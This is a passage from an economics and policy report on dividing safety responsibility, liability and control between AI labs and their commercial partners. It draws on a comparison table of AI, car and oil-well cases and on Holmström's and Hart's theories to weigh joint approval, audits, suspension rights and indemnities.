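| OpenAI's models at Microsoft since April 2026 | OpenAI for its own releases; Microsoft's right to release a shelved model is not public | Both, under the 2025 terms | Each on its own servers | Each for its own copies; any right of recall is not public | Untested |
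| Siri AI | Apple | Apple; Google's part in the largest model is not public | Phones, Apple and Google; neither company can read requests | Apple; Google could cut off the largest model | Apple, to the EU, on competition only |
| Character.AI | Character Technologies | Character Technologies | Character Technologies, on Google's cloud from 2023 | Character Technologies; Google's contractual rights are not public | Both companies settled; terms not public |
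| Kumma bear | FoloToy | The lab for the model, FoloToy for instructions and filters | OpenAI or another lab | OpenAI for its own models, FoloToy for the toy | FoloToy lost access and paused sales |
| Mattel and OpenAI | Mattel claims full control; any veto for OpenAI is not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | No product yet |
| Claude at the Pentagon | The Department and cloud providers | Anthropic, only by training a new version | Cloud providers and the Department | Cloud providers and the Department | Anthropic lost defence business |
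| Tesla Autopilot, 2016 | Tesla | Tesla; Mobileye for its chip | Tesla | Tesla | The NTSB criticised Tesla's design; NHTSA found no defect |
| Uber test car, 2018 | Uber | Uber, with Volvo's cooperation on the brakes | Uber | Uber | The operator pleaded guilty; Uber settled |
| Chevrolet Bolt | GM | LG for batteries, GM for charging software | GM | GM, but it needed LG's parts | GM to owners; LG repaid most of the cost |
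| Macondo well | BP, with the agreement of Transocean's crew | BP | BP, Transocean and Halliburton | BP and Transocean | BP 67 percent of the fault, Transocean 30, Halliburton 3; Anadarko paid a fine |

In nearly every row, the company that sold or ran the product also decided when to release it. The supplier of the difficult part often knew more about that part's weaknesses but could do little except warn. OpenAI could do more about FoloToy because it ran the model itself. The Pentagon case is unusual because the customer helps decide when a new version goes into use.

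The companies that bore the consequences were often not the ones in control. Anthropic lost business over a model it could neither alter nor switch off, and Anadarko paid a fine for a well it did not run. Microsoft ran the test in India and could have stopped it, but faced no known penalty. The Bolt is the main exception, because the law had made GM responsible before any of the cars caught fire.

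All the "not public" entries are in the AI rows. Investigators and courts obtained most of the corresponding facts about the cars and the well. The cases in the table are also a poor sample of partnerships in general, since most became known because something went wrong.

### Why sharing a loss weakens care

Two companies that share responsibility often don't take full care or monitor each other. Holmström (1982) explained why in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. He studied groups whose members produce one result together when nobody can observe each member's effort. Rewards and penalties can then depend only on the result, so each member has a reason to leave some of the work to the others.

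Suppose a lab and a partner build a product with an expected harm of 300 (all amounts are in thousands of dollars). Each company chooses a level of care, e, at a cost of e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Each unit of care by either company reduces the expected harm by 10, so more care is worthwhile until the next unit costs 10, at e = 10.

| How the companies divide the harm | Care taken | Harm prevented | Cost of care | Net gain |
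|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 10 and 10 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Half each | 5 and 5 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 90 percent and 10 percent | 9 and 1 | 100 | 41 | 59 |
| One company bears everything | 10 and 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A company that bears half the harm saves only 5 from each unit of care, so it stops at 5 units. With a 90–10 split, the companies choose 9 units and 1 unit. They prevent the same amount of harm as with an even split but spend more, because one company takes expensive extra precautions while the other neglects cheap ones.

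No other division of the bill gets both companies to 10. To do that, each would have to lose the full 10 whenever it omitted the last unit of care, so together they would pay 20 for 10 of harm. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes that fills gaps in Holmström's proof, shows that the same problem defeats rules with sudden jumps, such as a large penalty once harm passes some level. Because nobody knows who took too little care, the rule has to deter every member at once, and one member's shortfall is too small to cover all the penalties.

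Holmström's remedy is to drop the requirement that the payments add up to the result. In Border's example, each member gets a bonus worth more than its effort if the team reaches the best result, and nothing otherwise. The bonuses add up to less than the team produces, so someone outside the team has to keep the rest.

For accidents, the equivalent is a fine on top of compensation. The injured person is compensated once for the full loss and the state collects the rest, so each company can be made to pay an amount equal to the whole loss. Joint and several liability does not do this, because the companies still split the cost of a single loss when they settle with each other. The pollution penalties after Macondo came closer, since the government collected them in addition to damages.

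Making the companies pay more than the harm gives them a stronger reason to conceal an accident, and a small partner may refuse to risk ruin over another company's mistake. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that Holmström's remedy does not generally produce the best level of effort when team members dislike risk.

Owning shares in a partner has a milder effect of the same kind. OpenAI confirmed in April 2026 that Microsoft remains a major shareholder. If Microsoft still owned 27 percent and the companies split a loss equally, Microsoft would bear its own half and 27 percent of OpenAI's half, or 63.5 percent of the loss. In the example, it would choose care of 6.35 instead of 5, and the net gain would rise from 75 to about 81. But the shares also give Microsoft part of OpenAI's profit from an early launch, which weakens its incentive for care.

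### When one company should bear everything

If only the lab can reduce the risk, the best result is care of 10 from the lab and a gain of 50. The lab chooses this only if it bears the whole loss. If it bears half, it chooses care of 5 and the gain falls to 37.5. Making the partner bear some of the loss achieves nothing, because the partner has no precautions to take.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed a rule based on this idea, under which a court would ask which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The court would not have to make the comparison itself, which is a considerable advantage when the product is a language model.

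Most partnerships fall between these two examples. If a unit of the lab's care prevents 10 units of harm and a unit of the partner's prevents 5, the best division of a single bill is 80 percent for the lab and 20 percent for the partner. The shares are proportional to the squares of 10 and 5, so responsibility should be divided more unevenly than the companies' ability to prevent harm. GM and LG also reached an uneven division, in which LG, the maker of the defective batteries, covered nearly all of the cost of the recall.

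With AI, the cheapest cost avoider may differ from one failure to the next. FoloToy could have added a filter to stop its bear from discussing matches, whichever model it used. OpenAI was better placed to repair safeguards that weakened in long conversations, because one repair would have helped every product built on the model. A law or contract that makes one company responsible for all failures will sometimes assign a failure to the company less well placed to prevent it.

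*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same economics to systems of AI agents and warns that a party that bears none of a loss will do too little to prevent it. It gives the example of a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step and may be blamed for an error that began in the agent's memory or search software. The operator of Uber's test car was in a similar position. She was clearly at fault, but punishing her gave Uber's engineers little reason to design the braking differently.

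A lab may take some care even if nobody can sue it, because partners will pay more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one lab selling access to several competing companies, which bear all the costs of accidents. The lab decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates its fees. The companies add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

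In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads the companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the lab may invest too little, because it pays for the training before the negotiation and receives only part of the benefit. Tsoy's formulas imply that the lab does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry if it charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power, its partners also do some training, and its safety data is moderately useful for their tasks (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). Charging by the amount of text processed gives the lab even less reason to invest.

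Making the lab liable changes little in this model, because the lab can recover the expected cost through its fees. This weakens Calabresi's argument, but only where the companies can judge the risk and afford the fees. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks, so it fits a travel agency's chatbot better than a system that might help someone build a weapon.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) found that a weak safety rule that applies only to the partner can make a product less safe than no rule at all, presumably because the lab leaves more of the work to the partner. This happened in two of the three fields of use in an illustration. Tsoy did not find the effect in a model with competition and bargaining, so it may depend on the assumptions. In both models, a minimum standard for the lab improves safety unless it is so strict that the lab leaves the market.

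### Who decides what the contract left out

Liability affects how much care a company wants to take, but the company also needs the right to act. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) points out that no contract covers everything, so someone must have the power to decide the cases it leaves out. He calls this power the residual control right and argues that owning an asset means holding it.

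His example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their contract sets the price and quantity of coal for many years but does not mention ash. The mine's owner may then supply coal with a high ash content, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The plant's owner can offer money for cleaner coal, but there is no other mine nearby, so the mine's owner can demand a high price. A plant owner who foresees this might build at an equal distance from several mines, or buy the mine. But buying the mine would give its manager less reason to think of improvements, because each one would need permission.

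Hart's theory fits the Indian test well. If the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI was unclear about trials on the public, Microsoft could decide, because it had the model on its servers. Tesla likewise decided how long drivers could let go of the wheel, whatever Mobileye believed the two companies had agreed.

The Pentagon's phrase "any lawful use" comes close to defining residual control, because it gives the buyer every use the law does not forbid. Anthropic was willing to concede that right with two exceptions. Companies that sell AI to other parts of the government soon faced the prospect of a similar demand. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. The clause would have overridden a seller's own terms of sale, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).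 The draft also gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", which the GSA dropped in June, according to the same law firm's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

In one respect, the theory fits AI models less well than it fits a coal mine. The mine is in one place, so its owner can decide what comes out of it. But a model's weights can be stored in several places, so Microsoft and OpenAI can each have final control over their own copies without either having it over the model as a whole.

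Early on, OpenAI depended on a single supplier of computing power, Microsoft, which made it risky for OpenAI to object to anything Microsoft did. OpenAI has since moved towards using several suppliers. Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's cloud business in late 2025, a few months before OpenAI became free to sell through any provider.

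Hart adds that buying the mine is worth little if its manager is indispensable. Character Technologies was in roughly the reverse situation, since it kept the right to change its app after its founders had returned to Google.

### Reputation, poverty and honest mistakes

Both theories leave out reputation, which may explain why some companies were careful without being forced to be. Mattel delayed its product before any court or regulator had intervened. Holmström's arithmetic also doesn't apply to reputation, because the partners don't have to split a single loss. One scandal can destroy the reputations of both a lab and its partner. But reputation only encourages care if the public knows whom to blame, and people who wrote about the Kumma bear could not agree on which lab's model had said what.

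A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes will take less care than the law intends. In the one-company example, if FoloToy were liable for the entire loss but could pay only a fifth of it, it would choose care of 2 instead of 10, and the gain would be 18 instead of 50. Hart points out that private bargaining also fails when one side has no money. A small toy maker cannot pay a lab to retrain a model, even if the repair would be worth far more to families than it would cost.

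Neither theory helps much when people are simply mistaken. The men who misread the pressure test at Macondo were on the rig themselves, so they could hardly have had a stronger incentive to read it correctly. Larger penalties might have persuaded BP to write a better procedure months earlier, but that night the crew needed someone to question their interpretation of the test.

### Joint approval and a named operator

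Microsoft and OpenAI approved releases jointly through a safety board, though it is not public whether each company had a veto. The board did some good with OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4, but it failed in India because Microsoft could release the model without the board's approval.

A veto is more reliable if the companies build it into the technology. The lab could deliver the weights only after both sides approve, or the servers could accept only model versions that both have signed. The second method is feasible, since Apple's devices already refuse to send requests to servers running software that Apple has not signed. But it would not stop a partner that had a usable copy of the model and other servers to run it on.

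Joint approval probably causes more delay than any other tool. Either company can hold up a launch to get a better price, much as the coal mine could. Joint approval also creates a competition problem when the partners sell rival products, as Microsoft and OpenAI do, because each learns the other's plans and can slow them down. An outside reviewer could see the test results without passing on launch dates, and the contract could require a company that refuses a launch to give a written safety reason.

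Naming an operator takes much less time. At Macondo, it was clear that BP was running the well, but this helped the court afterwards more than it had helped the crew. Naming an operator may even encourage the other companies to take less care, like the company in the example that bears only 10 percent of the harm.

The GSA's revised clause improves on naming a single party. According to PubKGroup, it distinguishes between the developer of a language model, the system operator, the integrator and the service provider, and passes the relevant duties down to subcontractors in those roles. This would help in a chain like the one that brought Claude to the military, although the clause exempts some commercial products with an embedded language model. The clause is only a proposal, and the agency is seeking more comments before it begins formal rulemaking, according to BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*.

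### The power to stop

OpenAI used its power to stop a product when it suspended FoloToy, and the suspension worked well, at least for OpenAI's own models. Transocean's crew had the power to stop work at Macondo but did not use it. Anthropic had no such power over Claude on classified networks, but the Pentagon's fear that the company might interfere still contributed to Anthropic's exclusion. A lab that wants the power to stop a product therefore has to convince customers that it will not use it in a commercial dispute, as Tesla accused Mobileye of doing with its chips.

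In venture capital contracts, investors often gain control of a start-up if its earnings or net worth fall below an agreed level, according to research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg that Hart describes. If the company does very well, they give up most of their control. A lab and its partner could similarly agree that the partner runs the product until it fails a specified test or receives a certain number of serious complaints, after which the lab may suspend it.

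If an event is meant to shift control, both sides have to be able to verify that it happened. OpenAI's old AGI clause tied a shift in control to an event that was too vague.

Suspension disrupts customers who rely on the product, so the contract should cover what replaces the product in the meantime. Crowell & Moring reports that the GSA's June draft requires written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government ends a contract for cause. That process is fair for a missed deadline, but too slow for a chatbot telling people to mix dangerous chemicals. A short suspension while the companies investigate would be a better first step than termination.

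### Notices and audits

The American order on crash reports required both manufacturers and operators to file them, which produced some duplicates. The GSA's proposal would require notice of an incident within 72 hours. The published summaries of Microsoft and OpenAI's agreements include no similar duty for the two companies to notify each other.

Amazon's Bedrock service shows where such a duty is needed. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* states that Anthropic is the seller of its models there, and customers accept a version of Anthropic's terms dated August 2025. But AWS runs the models and keeps any logs, so a customer with a complaint has a contract with a company that cannot know what happened unless AWS or the customer tells it.

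Notices take staff time and may expose private conversations. They also create evidence of what a company knew, so after the Character.AI ruling a cautious lawyer may advise writing down as little as possible. A fixed list of reportable events would make that advice harder to follow. It would also let rivals share facts about a fault without discussing prices or future products.

Audit rights address the cause of Holmström's problem, which is that nobody can see who took care. If a lab can check whether its partner ran the agreed tests, it can penalise the partner for skipping them instead of relying on the partner's share of any eventual harm to motivate it. In the example, two companies that split the harm equally could gain up to 25 from a perfect audit, so it would be worth buying for any price below that.

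None of the AI cases includes a published right for a lab to inspect its partner's safety tests. Macondo shows the risk of relying on audits alone. BP's own review had found fault with most of its bridging documents, yet the rig kept operating under a poor one. An audit right therefore needs a deadline for fixing problems and a consequence for missing it. The usual objection is that inspection would expose trade secrets, which the GSA's June draft exempts from its documentation duties. An independent auditor could still examine them under a confidentiality agreement, though this would delay release somewhat.

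### Indemnities

BP had promised to indemnify its contractors for some of their losses, and the court enforced that promise. A company that expects someone else to pay has less reason to be careful. In the example, a partner with a complete indemnity takes no care, and the gain falls to 50.

A promise to cover another company's losses does less damage to the incentive for care if it comes from the company that can prevent those losses at the lowest cost, as when a battery maker covers the cost of defective batteries. The promise should also exclude losses that the protected company caused by skipping an agreed test or removing a safeguard. Transocean kept some reason to be careful because it still had to pay civil penalties.

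Indemnities do not have to delay a launch, so they are probably easier to agree on than a veto. But a large lab can afford to promise cover that a small one cannot, and a customer worried about lawsuits may choose the large lab even if the small one has the safer model.
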